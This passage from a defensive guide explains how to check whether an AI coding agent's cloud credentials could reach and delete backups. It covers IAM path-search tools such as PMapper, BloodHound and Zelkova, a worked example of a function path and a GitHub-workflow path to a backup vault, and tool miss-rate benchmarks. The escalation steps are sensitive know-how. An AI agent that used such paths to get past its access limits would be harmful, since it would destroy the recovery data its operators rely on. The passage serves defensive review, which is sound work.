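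Hu and Khurshid's templates would need an addition to handle locks. To keep the search small, their tool discards every permission that is neither the target nor part of a template. Removing a vault lock doesn't move permissions between entities, so the tool would discard DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration. Until a developer adds locks to the model, the reviewer has to run a separate search with that permission as the target.

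Shevrin and Margalit left time out of their model, and Hu and Khurshid's rule has no term for it, so neither would show a backup expiring early after someone shortened its retention. A search has to treat shortening retention as a separate target.

### Letting a solver look for the path

Shevrin and Margalit's own method, bounded model checking, doesn't depend on accumulation. They describe the AWS configuration as a list of true-or-false facts, and each action as a rule for how those facts change. Each policy can be unchanged, rewritten or deleted. If the attacker can rewrite a policy, they assume the new version allows whatever the attacker wants. If the attacker deletes it, its allows and denies no longer apply.

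The program then builds a formula that is true only if the attacker can reach the target in one step. It passes the formula to a solver, which is software that looks for values that make it true. If the solver finds some, those values show the path. Otherwise the program tries two steps, then three, and so on up to a limit.

A security team at a large financial institution used the tool on about 100 accounts that were not yet in production. The team made 141 requests, each to check whether anyone could reach a particular target. The tool found paths for 99 of them and none within ten steps for the other 42. Shevrin and Margalit report that the targets in those 42 cases were in fact out of reach, but they caution that the search didn't prove this, because a longer path could exist. The original algorithm includes a test that can sometimes rule out paths of every length, which Shevrin and Margalit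 left out to concentrate on finding paths.

The list of modelled actions contains none from AWS Backup, so the model can't include a step that removes a vault's lock or deletes its access policy. A developer would have to add those actions before a company could rely on the method for this question. The limit of ten steps is probably a smaller weakness, because longer paths were rarer in the results and only two of the paths that the tool found had five steps.

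Where the model lacks information, Shevrin and Margalit usually assume whatever favors the attacker. If the model doesn't cover a condition in a policy, they assume that an allow applies and a deny doesn't. They also assume that the attacker can log in to every virtual machine. These assumptions can cause false alarms but not missed paths. However, the model can include only a fixed number of new resources, so it could miss a path that needs more.

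AWS uses a solver for a narrower task. In 2018, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described Zelkova, a tool that turns a policy into a logical formula:

the policy allows a request ⇔ some allow statement matches it ∧ ¬(some deny statement matches it)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A solver can compare two policies written in this form. In the paper's example, policy X lets students read an exam, and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course's folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova can prove that Y allows every request that X allows. The reverse is false, because Y also lets strangers read the folder, which the policy's author probably didn't intend.

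An administrator can use such a comparison to check that a role's trust policy stays within a limit. For role C, the limit could be a policy that lets only B assume the role. The solver then looks for any request that C's trust policy allows but the limit doesn't. If it proves that none exists, the result covers every possible principal and every combination of conditions, which no list of test requests could do.

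Wildcards in policies make this problem, in the worst case, as hard as the safety question for systems that can't create anything. But Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of real questions within 160 milliseconds, so worst-case theory is a poor guide to whether a check is practical. Zelkova returns "unknown" when it runs out of time or meets a construct it can't handle, and a reviewer shouldn't take that to mean the credentials can't delete backups.

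Zelkova examines policies as currently written. It could prove that only B can assume C, but this proof wouldn't show that the agent can assume B, or that the agent can first edit C's trust policy. To find such paths, a tool has to connect the answers, for example by using a solver to decide whether each arrow exists and a graph search to follow the arrows. An Amazon paper, *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning*, supports this combination. It argues that checks for privilege escalation often have to relate resources in different services, and that tools which only match patterns in policy text raise false alarms and miss real problems. AWS built IAM Access Analyzer on Zelkova, according to HCSS's *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020).

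### No false alarms and no missed paths

A search can come with a guarantee that every path it reports is real, or with a guarantee that it reports every real path. If P is the set of real paths from the start set to the target set, and Q is the set of paths that the tool reports, these are:

no false alarms: Q ⊆ P

no missed paths: P ⊆ Q

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. A clean result means that Q is empty. If the tool guarantees only that it raises no false alarms (Q ⊆ P), an empty Q doesn't show whether P is empty, because a program that never reported anything would meet the same guarantee. An empty Q proves that P is empty, and therefore that the backups are isolated from the agent, only if the tool guarantees that it misses no paths (P ⊆ Q).

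Vendors and researchers often call a tool "sound", but the word can refer to either guarantee. Backes and colleagues call Zelkova sound because it considers every possible request and so doesn't miss one that breaks a limit. Shevrin and Margalit say their model is not sound because it may report paths that would fail in practice. A reviewer who sees the word in a product description should ask the vendor which meaning applies.

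Hu and Khurshid's tool reports a path only when it has found a concrete sequence of steps, so it raises no false alarms within their model. They also built a version for customers who don't want to disclose their whole configuration. In this version, the customer can decline to answer questions such as whether a certain role has a certain permission, and the tool reports a path only if the customer has confirmed every permission the path needs. The reported paths are therefore real however little the customer discloses, but the tool can miss others. A customer who declined every question would get a clean result even if a path existed.

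An accumulating search ends with R, the set of all principals that the agent can act as, and the reviewer can use R to check a clean result. No path exists in the model if R contains the whole start set, no modelled step leads from R to a principal outside it, and the principals in R can't perform any action in the target set, even together. A second program can confirm these conditions in one pass over the graph, without repeating the search or trusting the tool that did it. This removes the imbalance that Harrison and colleagues described, at least for a model in which nothing is lost. The reviewer should therefore ask for the full list of principals in R, which can also expose mistakes. If the agent starts deployments every day but the deployment role isn't on the list, the tool has missed an arrow in the graph.

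Even a valid proof of this kind applies only to the operations in the model. Hu and Khurshid's tool missed no paths in their own tests, but they attribute this to its 219 templates and note that new AWS services may require more templates. Someone has to recognise that an operation is dangerous before it can become a template or a rule. When it is unclear whether a step would work, a tool meant to prove isolation should count it as possible.

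The proof also covers only the configuration that the tool collected. If the tool had no permission to read one of the company's accounts, the graph contains no arrows through that account, so the search can miss a path to backup deletion. The configuration can also change after the tool has read it. The reviewer should check which accounts the tool could read, and repeat the search when roles or policies change.

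The reviewer supplies the start set, and the search can't find credentials missing from it. Suppose an administrator removes the agent's permission to assume B, and a new search from A finds no path to the backups. That result may be correct for A, but if an old access key on the agent's machine belongs to a user who can assume B, the agent can still reach C and delete the recovery points.

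## A worked analysis: from a coding agent's role to a backup vault

The case below is invented. As in the opening example, the company has a production account and a backup account, but the roles are different, and role B now belongs to the backup account.

A coding agent works in production under role A, which can change the code of a cloud function that checks each morning whether the night's backups finished. The function runs as role F, and F may assume role B in the backup account to look up the results. B's trust policy names the whole production account. An administrator reused B for this job because it already existed, but B can also delete recovery points in vault V.

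The agent can also push code to a GitHub repository. The company maintains its vaults through workflows, automated jobs that GitHub runs from files in that repository. The workflows act as role G in the backup account, and G's trust policy accepts a workflow from any branch. G can delete recovery points in V and remove V's governance lock.

Both arrangements resemble real ones. tecRacer's *Map out your IAM with PMapper* describes a customer whose developers could attach an existing role to a function and change the function's code. One of the available roles could create new policies, so every developer had indirect administrator rights, and probably nobody knew. SpecterOps (2026) recounts a breach in which intruders used a stolen GitHub token and a federated link to reach an AWS administrator role.

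### Listing the start set

Role A is only one of the credentials in the start set.

| Kind of credential | In this case | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own role | Role A | Settings of the machine or service that runs the agent |
| Secrets it can read | The password of a test database | Secret stores, configuration files and environment variables |
| Tokens its tools hold | A GitHub token that can push to the repository | Settings of each tool the agent uses |
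| Permissions it borrows from a user | Maria's read-only access to production, when she starts the agent from her laptop | Sign-in sessions on the laptop, and grants that let the agent act for a user |

Software can find some of these. Netwrix's *Exporting AIHound Data to BloodHound CE* describes a scanner that looks for credentials belonging to AI tools. It records keys, tokens, configuration files, environment variables and MCP servers (programs that connect AI tools to outside services), and can export them to BloodHound. It checks only the tools on its list, so the reviewer still has to ask the team what else the agent uses. For permissions an agent borrows from users, BloodHound's commercial edition has an extension covering Microsoft's agent identities and delegated identities, according to Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security*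 (2026).

Stored secrets take more manual work. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) presents a free program that collects AWS configuration for BloodHound. AWSHound records which principals can read an entry in Parameter Store, an AWS service for settings and secrets, but it never requests the value. Its data therefore doesn't show whether an entry holds a harmless setting or another user's access key, and a path search ends at that entry. The reviewer has to find out what each readable secret gives access to and add the result to the start set. In this example, the database password doesn't give access to anything in the cloud.

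The list can also grow during the search. F may be able to read secrets that A can't, and an agent that can run code as F can read them too, so the reviewer repeats the inventory for each principal that the search adds.

### Collecting the configuration

The target set is the full table from the section on provider documentation. To keep the example short, the analysis below covers only two entries: deleting a recovery point in V and removing V's lock.

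The reviewer then collects configuration from the production account, the backup account, GitHub, any other identity provider such as Okta, and the organization's management account, which controls the other accounts and holds the service control policies. AWSHound can start from the management account, list every active account and enter each one through a role that has the same name in every account. If it can't enter an account, it logs the failure and continues, so the reviewer should compare the accounts in the graph with the company's own list before reading any results.

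The role that lets AWSHound into every account could also be a step in an attack path. Anyone who can assume it from the management account can enter the backup account, usually as an administrator. The management account therefore belongs in the graph, with an arrow to each account it can enter. Each account's root user belongs there too, because root can remove V's governance lock. The reviewer draws arrows to a root user from anything that would help someone sign in as root, including the mailbox that receives its password resets. An agent with an e-mail tool might be able to read that mailbox, but a second sign-in factor that it can't reach would stop it from signing in as root.

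In this case, the agent has no access to the mailbox or to any principal in the management account. Access to a management account can be hard to notice. SpecterOps built a demonstration organization in which a user's only policy let it change the code of one function in a development account. From there, the user could move through staging and production to an administrator role in the management account. Several steps had conditions, such as a required tag, that looked like sensible restrictions on their own. SpecterOps had seen every step in real environments.

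### From policies to arrows

Before drawing an arrow, AWSHound replaces the wildcards in each policy with the actions they cover and works out the caller's effective permissions.

Suppose A's policy also lets it create functions and pass any role to them. That policy alone would let A create a function that runs as an administrator. But A's permissions boundary allows it only to create and change functions and to write logs, so A can't pass a role and AWSHound draws no arrow. SpecterOps uses this combination to show how a reader can misjudge a policy, since neither the policy nor the boundary contains a deny. If an administrator later adds the missing permission to the boundary, the arrow appears at the next collection.

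When a condition depends on facts that exist only at the time of a request, such as the caller's network address, AWSHound assumes that an allow applies and a deny doesn't, as Shevrin and Margalit's model does. This caution doesn't extend to encryption keys. AWSHound draws no arrow to a key if it couldn't read the key's policy, and it leaves out access to keys from other accounts, so the reviewer has to check those keys by hand.

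AWSHound's rule for role assumption also needs a manual check. SpecterOps states that the caller needs both its own permission to assume the role and the role's trust, even within one account. AWS, however, doesn't require the caller to have that permission when a trust policy in the same account names it directly. A tool that follows the stricter rule would miss the arrow from that caller to the role. The reviewer should therefore search production's trust policies for A and F by name. Here, none of them names either role.

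B's trust policy names an account, so the reviewer has to work out which principals in that account can assume B. Neph, a graph tool from the security consultancy SRA, draws a single arrow from the trusted account and leaves this step to the user. Kallio's *IAMGraph* describes a tool that automates it. The tool records whom each role trusts, then checks the permissions of the principals in a trusted account and adds a separate arrow for each one that can assume the role. For B, this produces an arrow from F but none from A, which has no permission to assume B.

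The collected configuration gives seven arrows:

| From | To | Why the step is possible | Where an administrator can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The function | A may change its code | Production |
| The function | F | The function runs as F | Production |
| F | B | F may assume B, and B trusts all of production | Either account |
| B | V | B may delete recovery points | Backup account |
| A | The repository | The agent's token can push to it | GitHub |
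| The repository | G | G trusts workflows from any branch | Backup account |
| G | V | G may delete recovery points and remove the lock | Backup account |

The GitHub token isn't part of role A, but the same agent holds both, so the table starts both sets of arrows at A.

### The direct question and the search

A reviewer who asked only whether A can delete a recovery point in V would find that it cannot, and would approve the agent. A's policies grant no permissions in AWS Backup, which would reject a deletion request from another account anyway.

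The search starts at A. Its first round adds F, through the function, and G, through the repository. The next round adds B, and the one after that adds nothing. The agent can therefore act as four principals:

R = {A, F, G, B}

Two of them have permission to delete recovery points, and the graph contains a path to each:

function path: A → function → F → B → V

GitHub path: A → repository → G → V

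B can't remove V's governance lock, so AWS would refuse B's deletion request while the lock is in place. G can remove the lock, and the agent could then delete recovery points as either role. If an administrator closed only the GitHub path, the agent could still act as B, and only the lock would protect the backups. Anyone with the right permission could remove it for ordinary maintenance. The reviewer should therefore treat the function path as a real route to deletion and close it too.

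### How PMapper answers the query

PMapper accepts the question in nearly the same words. NCC Group's *Query Reference* gives the form `can <principal> do <action> with <resource>`. The reviewer enters A as the principal, the deletion permission as the action, and the recovery points in V as the resource.

PMapper simulates the request on a local copy of the policies, first for A and then for each principal that A can become. In tecRacer's sample output, a principal with its own permission "IS authorized", while one that needs another role "CAN call" the action "THRU" that role, followed by the steps. For A, PMapper should report the chain through F and B. The nodes in its graph are users and roles, so the function appears only as the reason A can become F.

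The reviewer has to load both accounts, because the function path crosses from one to the other. PMapper gained arrows between accounts in version 1.1.0, according to NCC Group's *Releases*. *Tool Release* (Steringer, 2021) lists the resources whose policies that version stores: storage buckets, encryption keys and two kinds of message channel, but not vaults. If V's access policy denied deletion to B, PMapper would still report the function path, and the reviewer would have to read the policy to find the denial.

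The query about A won't find the GitHub path, because the graph has no node for a repository. The reviewer can instead query the backup account for "who can do" the deletion. The results include both B and G because each has its own permissions, even if nobody has noticed G's link to GitHub. The reviewer then reads each role's trust policy to see who can assume it. This takes little time, since a backup account should have few such roles, and it can reveal paths that a search from the agent misses.

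### How BloodHound represents the case

BloodHound's graph consists of points, called nodes, joined by one-way arrows, called edges, that run in the direction of access. SpecterOps' *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (2025) gives the example of a user who belongs to a group that controls a Windows domain. One edge runs from the user to the group and another from the group to the domain, so the search finds a path from the user to the domain. An edge from the group to the user would record membership just as accurately, but SpecterOps points out that it would reveal no attack path, because a group doesn't control its members.

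In BloodHound, roles, functions and storage buckets are all nodes. With AWSHound's data, three edges cover most of the function path: A can update the function's code, the function runs as F, and F can assume B.

BloodHound's path search follows only edges that its model marks as traversable. SpecterOps explains that, in general, an edge qualifies if someone could use it to take control of the node at its end. AWSHound has 156 kinds of edge, 36 of them traversable. The edge that records whom a trust policy names is not traversable, because the caller may lack permission to assume the role. AWSHound draws the edge showing that F can assume B only after checking both the trust policy and F's permissions, so that edge is traversable.

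AWSHound marks every edge to an encryption key as non-traversable, since using a key doesn't give anyone a new identity. This suits a search for new identities better than a search for damage, because the path search won't report permission to rewrite a key's policy, which is in the target set. To find that permission, the reviewer has to list the principals in R and write a query in Cypher, BloodHound's query language, to look up their edges to keys.

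Some edges represent a combination of permissions. If a role can create roles, attach policies to them and assume them, AWSHound draws a traversable edge from that role to the whole account, because the role can make itself an administrator. Another traversable edge runs from the account to everything in it. But the combined edge starts from a single principal, so the reviewer still has to check R for pairs of permissions split between roles, such as deletion and lock removal.

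AWSHound doesn't collect AWS Backup configuration, so V is missing from the graph. The reviewer can add it through OpenGraph, BloodHound's format for data from other systems. This takes two files. The data file contains a node for V and edges to it from B and G. The extension definition schema defines the new kinds of node and edge and sets whether each kind of edge is traversable. The reviewer should mark the deletion edge as traversable so that a path can end at V. This creates no false paths beyond V, because no edges leave it.

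Without the schema, BloodHound still accepts and displays the data. SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Overview* calls the result a generic graph and lists path search among the features such a graph lacks. SpecterOps adds that BloodHound treats all edges in a generic graph as non-traversable. A reviewer could therefore see B, V and the edge between them and still get no path from A to V.

The GitHub path needs data from another collector. SpecterOps' *GH_CanAssumeIdentity* describes a traversable edge from a repository, branch or deployment environment to the cloud role it can assume, which covers the link to G. There are two places where this path could break:

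- The edge from a GitHub token to its repository is non-traversable, because SpecterOps treats it as a record of the token's scope. A search that starts at the agent's token can stop there. The reviewer should also start a search at the repository itself.
- The GitHub documentation calls the destination "AWSRole", while AWSHound uses "AWS_Role". The reviewer should look up G and confirm that the edge from the repository and the edge to V meet at the same node.

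Because both paths are already known, they also serve as a test of BloodHound. If it doesn't show them before anyone changes a policy, a clean result afterwards isn't evidence that the change removed them.

### Cutting the paths

The function path and the GitHub path share no arrows, so an administrator has to remove at least one from each to close both. If every path had passed through one role or permission (a "choke point" in BloodHound's terminology), a single change there could have closed them all.

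On the function path, an administrator could remove the agent's permission to change the function, but the agent may need that permission for its work. Code signing is a milder restriction that makes the function accept only code signed by a trusted publisher, according to AWS's *UpdateFunctionCode*. It helps only if the agent can't get its own code signed, and many deployment systems sign any code that passes their tests.

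Cutting the arrow from F to B is better. The backup account's administrators should do this by narrowing B's trust policy to one named role, H, which only the backup team uses. Removing F's permission to assume B would also cut the arrow, but B would still trust the whole production account, so a production administrator could later give the permission to another role. After narrowing the policy, the backup account's administrators have to check that the agent can't become H. A search from A to H covers most of this, including whether A can edit H's trust policy or change code that runs as H.

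The morning check still needs to read backup results, so the administrators can give F a new role in the backup account that can only read them. F can then continue its work without permission to delete anything.

On the GitHub path, the administrators change G's trust policy to accept only one branch. Astrix Security explains that the subject field of a workflow's token can include the repository and branch. Insomni'Hack's *Abusing misconfigured OIDC authentication in cloud environments* (2024) shows a trust policy that requires an exact match with one repository and its main branch. Protecting the main branch without changing the trust policy would achieve little because, as SpecterOps notes, anyone with write access can create a new branch unless a rule covering all branches blocks it.

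The cut also depends on the agent being unable to write to main. SpecterOps describes two gates on a protected GitHub branch. The first requires a review before a change can enter the branch, or locks the branch, and the second limits who may push. A branch can have a protection rule with neither gate active, in which case anyone with write access can still change it. Repository administrators can bypass both gates by default. GitHub has a setting that applies the rules to administrators too, but it only stops them from bypassing the review gate. The agent's token should therefore have no administrator rights and no permission to bypass either gate.

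Two other routes could reopen the path. A role that can edit the protection rules can remove them, which SpecterOps represents as a separate traversable edge. Some workflows run code from a proposed change before anyone has accepted it, and SpecterOps warns that such workflows can give that code access to cloud tokens. The company should make sure that no workflow able to act as G runs unreviewed code.

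After these changes, the agent can still propose a change to a vault workflow, and a person decides whether to accept it. That person should be on the backup team, because an approved change runs with G's permissions.

### A compliance lock as an alternative

The administrators could also leave the arrows unchanged and put V's lock into compliance mode. Once the lock became permanent, neither B nor G could delete a recovery point early, even if the reviewer had never noticed the GitHub link.

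However, the lock doesn't stop the agent from becoming B or G and using their other permissions, such as editing backup plans or disabling the encryption key. Cutting the arrows removes the agent's access to all of those roles' permissions. The lock also applies to the company, so if someone backs up data that the company must erase, nobody can delete that recovery point until its retention period ends.

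The company should cut the arrows in any case, because the compliance lock still allows some damage. It should also add the lock if losing the existing backups would be worse than being unable to delete one early. The lock protects those backups even if the search missed a path to them.

### Rerunning the search

The reviewer collects the configuration again and repeats the search from every entry in the start set. This can be quick. SpecterOps reports one run in which AWSHound processed an organization with more than 500 accounts in about 15 minutes, producing about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges.

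In the new graph, A can still change the function and the function still runs as F. F can assume the new read-only role, here called L, but not B. The repository's main branch leads to G, but the agent can't write to that branch. The result is:

R = {A, F, L}

None of these roles can delete a recovery point or remove V's lock, so the search reports no path to either target.

An empty result alone doesn't establish this. Prowler's *Attack Paths*, a guide to another graph tool, lists three common reasons why a query returns nothing: the environment doesn't contain the pattern, the scan lacked permission to collect the data, or the graph server was unavailable. The reviewer can tell these apart by comparing the old and new graphs. Only the arrows that the administrators cut should be missing. If the arrow from A to the function has disappeared too, the collection probably failed. The searches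 from H and from the main branch should still find V, because those routes remain open on purpose.

### Checking with a simulator

AWS's policy simulator evaluates a request without carrying it out, so the reviewer can use it to check individual permissions independently of the graph tool. For example, it can confirm that L's policies don't allow L to delete recovery points.

The simulator can't confirm that the paths are gone. As SpecterOps describes it, each call tests one action for one principal in one account. A test of whether A can delete a recovery point would have returned a denial before the changes, and it still does. The result for F and B can also mislead the reviewer. If the administrators left F's own policy alone, a simulation in production can still return "allowed" for F assuming B, because the change that cut this path is in B's trust policy in the other account. The reviewer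 has to check both F's policy and B's trust policy.

### Trying it on a disposable vault

A live test shows what AWS does with a real request. The backup team creates a disposable vault in the backup account, with a worthless recovery point, the same access policy as V and its own governance lock. B's and G's permissions have to cover this vault too, or AWS would refuse a deletion for a reason that doesn't apply to V. The team should not use a compliance lock, because it couldn't remove the lock after the test.

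Ideally, the team runs the test before and after the cuts. Before the cuts, a tester with the agent's credentials should be able to reach the disposable recovery point through G and assume B through the function. After the cuts, AWS should refuse to let F assume B and refuse to give G's credentials to a workflow from an ordinary branch. The tester can check the step from A to the function with AWS's dry-run option, which checks access permissions without changing the function.

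The tester also needs a request that should succeed. If H can still assume B and delete a disposable recovery point once the lock is off, the vault and the test setup work. Without this comparison, the tester can't rule out that a refusal came from an expired token or a mistyped vault name.

The live test includes conditions and policies that the graph tool may have misread, so a refusal is stronger evidence that a step is blocked than a missing arrow in the graph. But the test covers only the steps the tester tries, so it can't reveal a path that begins with a credential missing from the start set.

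## Controlled tests: how many known paths the tools find

In the worked analysis, the reviewer already knew both paths to the vault, so they could tell whether a tool had missed one. Reviewers rarely know the paths in advance. Researchers measure how often tools miss paths by planting known ones in test accounts and counting how many each tool reports. A tool's miss rate is the share of planted paths it fails to report.

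Most of these tests measured whether a tool could find a route to administrator access, and none of the reported results cover backup deletion. They are still relevant because a path to a backup uses many of the same steps, such as changing a function's code or assuming a role.

### Thirty-one planted paths

Seth Art, then at the security testing company Bishop Fox, built a deliberately misconfigured AWS environment called IAM Vulnerable and ran four free tools on it in September 2021. *IAM Vulnerable* reports that PMapper found 22 of the 31 planted paths, Pacu 21, Cloudsplaining 19 and AWSPX 14. The tools missed 29%, 32%, 39% and 55% of the paths, respectively.

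The scores depended heavily on which paths Art had chosen. He took 21 from Gietzen's 2018 list and added ten. Pacu, which comes from the same company as that list, found all 21 and none of the ten. Cloudsplaining found 19 of the 21 and none of the ten, while PMapper found 15 of the 21 and seven of the ten. The added paths may have favored PMapper. Datadog Security Labs, where Art now works, says he found most of them by reading PMapper's source code.

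Art planted each path in its simplest form, with a single policy and everything else the path needed already in place. In a real account, a principal often gets its permissions from several policies. Cloudsplaining and AWSPX examined one policy at a time, so they could miss a path that needed permissions from two policies. Cloudsplaining and Pacu didn't follow chains of roles, so neither could have reported that A reaches C through B in the opening example.

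PMapper and Pacu together found 28 of the 31 paths. All four tools missed the other three. One of those three used permission to update a CloudFormation stack, a permission that a deployment agent may well hold. Combining tools helps less with longer paths, because if one tool recognises only the first step of a path and another recognises only the second, neither reports the path.

### How conditions cause misses and false alarms

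None of the four tools fully evaluated policy conditions. A tool that can't evaluate a condition has to treat it as either met or unmet, and either choice can be wrong.

| Statement with a condition | Tool assumes the condition is met | Tool assumes it is not met |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | False alarm if the agent can't meet it | Miss if the agent can meet it |
| Deny | Miss if the deny doesn't apply to the agent's request | False alarm if the deny does apply |

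Suppose B may assume C only from the company's network. If the tool treats this condition as unmet, it draws no arrow from B to C and misses a real path when the agent runs inside that network. If it treats the condition as met and the agent runs elsewhere, the tool reports a path that AWS would block.

Art considers conditions the hardest part of a policy for an outside tool to evaluate. The developer has to reproduce AWS's logic for each type of condition, and the tool may lack facts such as the caller's network address. PMapper let users supply such facts by hand when asking who could perform an action, but its built-in search for privilege escalation didn't fully evaluate conditions.

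IAM Vulnerable has two roles that test how a tool handles conditions on permissions. One role's permission works only with credentials issued after the start of 2020, a condition that is now always met, while the other's requires credentials issued before then, which is never met. A tool that reports the same result for both roles is wrong about one of them. AWSHound treats a conditional allow as applying and a conditional deny as not applying, which is the safer approach for an isolation check.

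### Clean results after a repair

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the same 31 paths to test a program that repairs what PMapper finds. For each risky principal, the program adds a policy that denies the permissions the path depends on. Unit 42's *IAM-Deescalate* reports that before the repair, PMapper found 24 paths, Pacu 21 and Cloudsplaining 19. PMapper found two more paths than in Art's test, which used an older version.

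After the repair, PMapper reported no paths, but seven of the 31 principals could still escalate their privileges. Pacu and Cloudsplaining each found five of those seven paths. A company that fixes everything its tool reports and then reruns it will normally get a clean result, even if paths the tool can't detect remain. The second run confirms the repairs but adds little evidence about other paths.

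Pacu reported nothing for 26 principals after the repair. Sixteen of these results correctly showed that a path Pacu had reported was gone. Eight were correct only by luck, since Pacu had not recognised those paths before the repair either. The remaining two were wrong. A reviewer who sees only the search after the repair can't tell these results apart.

Cloudsplaining, by contrast, still reported 14 paths that the repair had closed, because it examined each policy separately and didn't account for the new deny statements.

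### Same version, different scores

Another test shows how much a score can depend on the test account and the method of counting. In April 2026 the developer of a scanner called cloud-audit compared it with four others in *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (haitmg.pl, 2026). Of the 57 paths, 25 came from cloud-audit's own catalogue, as the developer points out, so the 32 from IAM Vulnerable give a fairer comparison.

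| Tool | Bishop Fox, 31 paths | Unit 42, 31 paths | haitmg.pl, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMapper | 22 | 24 | 14 |
| Pacu | 21 | 21 | Not tested |
| Cloudsplaining | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| AWSPX | 14 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Prowler | Not tested | Not tested | 31 |
| cloud-audit | Not tested | Not tested | 28 |

Unit 42 and haitmg.pl both tested PMapper 1.1.5, but they report different results for 12 of the 31 paths that both covered. One of the 12 is changing a function's code, the first step of the function path in the worked analysis. Unit 42 recorded that PMapper found it, while haitmg.pl recorded that PMapper missed it.

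The difference could come from the accounts. The haitmg.pl test used a new AWS account, and PMapper may not have reported some paths if the account contained nothing to take over. The scoring could also explain the difference. The developer searched each tool's output for the names of roles and methods, which at first gave another tool, CloudFox, a score of 36 out of 57, later corrected to 4. The developer warns that similar errors may remain in the other scores.

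Prowler missed only one of the 32 paths, a chain of three role assumptions, which was the case most like the path from A through B to C. PMapper found that chain, although it found few paths overall. The test scored Prowler's policy checks, which identify a risky policy but don't show which principals have it. A reviewer checking isolation should therefore look at which paths a tool found before comparing totals.

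In four of the 25 other paths, a principal removes a policy that restricts it, much as someone might delete a vault's access policy to get rid of a deny statement. Cloud-audit found all four, PMapper found two, and Prowler and Cloudsplaining found none.

### A growing list of paths

A tool that does well on an old list can still miss paths that researchers have documented since. When Datadog released its catalogue of 65 paths in December 2025, the open-source tools it had evaluated all missed the same 27 (42%). According to haitmg.pl, the tools whose coverage the catalogue records include PMapper, Cloudsplaining and Prowler.

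The 42% describes the catalogue, not the chance that a tool will miss a path in a particular company, because it counts every path equally and some are far more common than others. It also depends on which paths are listed. In the haitmg.pl test, the four tools other than cloud-audit together missed 15 of 57 paths, or 26%.

Some entries are close variants of known paths, which Datadog lists separately because a tool may detect one and miss another. For example, a tool may recognise permission to create a CloudFormation stack under an existing role but not the similar permissions for creating a stack set, which deploys the same stack to several accounts. For many paths, Datadog also separates the requirements for gaining administrator access from those for gaining only another principal's permissions, and the latter matter more for backups.

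Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (May 2026) turns the catalogue into more than 100 test environments that a team can deploy in its own AWS account. Datadog first built them to confirm that each published path worked, and every environment includes a script that carries out the path. Datadog later added multi-step paths and paths from a development account to a production account. In one environment, a user passes through three roles to reach a storage bucket, and Datadog counts the user and all three roles as having access to it. This test is closer to the backup question than most because its path ends at data.

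Art has also used AI to search for new paths, and he presented this work at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec on June 1, 2026. In the talk's abstract, which is the primary record of the work, he reports finding "over a dozen" new AWS paths (Art, 2026, *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow*). Language models proposed paths, and automated tests checked each one before publication because some of the proposals didn't work. The more exact figure of 17 comes from an AI-written review of the talk on the website Conference Intel (2026).

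Other researchers are finding paths in services built for AI agents. Art's June newsletter, *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* (2026), describes several that Sergio Garcia of BeyondTrust published, with demonstrations, in Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents. A tool that scored well on the 2018 list may not detect the first step an agent on that service could take.

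### Larger configurations and longer paths

IAM Vulnerable's cases contain only two or three entities each, so Hu and Khurshid built TAC-Bench to test TAC, their tool based on permission flows, on larger cases. TAC-Bench has 2,500 cases, which average 137 entities and 1,282 permissions.

The researchers generated the cases with gpt-5.4-mini, an OpenAI language model. The model first described an organization, varying its business, size and the data it most needed to protect. It then wrote a configuration containing a path based on documented attacks. Finally, it named one untrusted entity and one target permission and explained, step by step, how the entity could obtain that permission. The researchers checked every explanation by hand. They set aside 500 cases for testing and used the rest to train the version of TAC that works from partial information.

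They also tested the tools on the 31 public cases and on two real configurations from a cloud security startup. The table shows the share of cases in which each tool missed the path.

| Test set | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 synthetic cases | 12% | 20% | 26% | 0% |
| 31 public cases | 29% | 32% | 39% | 0% |
| 2 real configurations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

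TAC's miss rates of zero are less conclusive than they look, because every case contained a path. A program that always answered "path found" would also have missed none. Testing whether a tool can recognise isolation also requires configurations without a path.

Hu and Khurshid didn't measure false alarms because, in their view, all four tools report only real paths. But Unit 42 counted 14 false alarms from Cloudsplaining. Bishop Fox had already warned that Cloudsplaining could raise a false alarm when the deny was in a second policy, and that none of the tools it tested evaluated conditions properly.

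Hu and Khurshid also drew on AWS's documentation and earlier studies of privilege escalation for both the synthetic cases and TAC's templates, and they gave the language model the 31 public cases. If all those sources omit a kind of path, the tool and the test probably omit it too. The synthetic set was partly based on the public one, so those two aren't independent. The researchers nevertheless treat all three test sets as independent when they argue that success on them rules out overfitting (tailoring TAC to one source of cases).

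The two real configurations are the best check on this problem, but two cases are too few to estimate a miss rate. A tool that missed half of all such paths would still have a one-in-four chance of finding both. Both cases contained paths of at least five steps, so the other tools' failures show that they can miss long paths, but not how often they do.

On the public cases, the miss rates of the three older tools are identical to those from 2021, although Unit 42 found two more paths with a newer version of PMapper. This row therefore adds little new evidence about those tools. Bishop Fox and Unit 42 both recorded PMapper finding one path that used code execution, through changed function code, and another that used credential takeover, through a new access key. These results contradict Hu and Khurshid's explanation that PMapper misses paths because it doesn't cover either category at all.

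The results are good evidence that a tool with a longer list of possible steps finds more of the documented paths, but much weaker evidence that TAC would miss nothing in a company's own accounts.

A company could also ask a general coding agent to look for paths. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), a vendor's test of its own security product, Claude Code scored 0.44 and OpenAI's Codex 0.46 when asked for attack paths to privileged roles, while the product scored 0.83. When asked which resources another account could reach, Claude Code scored 0.25 and Codex 0.11. These scores give a reviewer little reason to rely on an agent's answer alone, though they aren't miss rates.

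### What a clean result is worth

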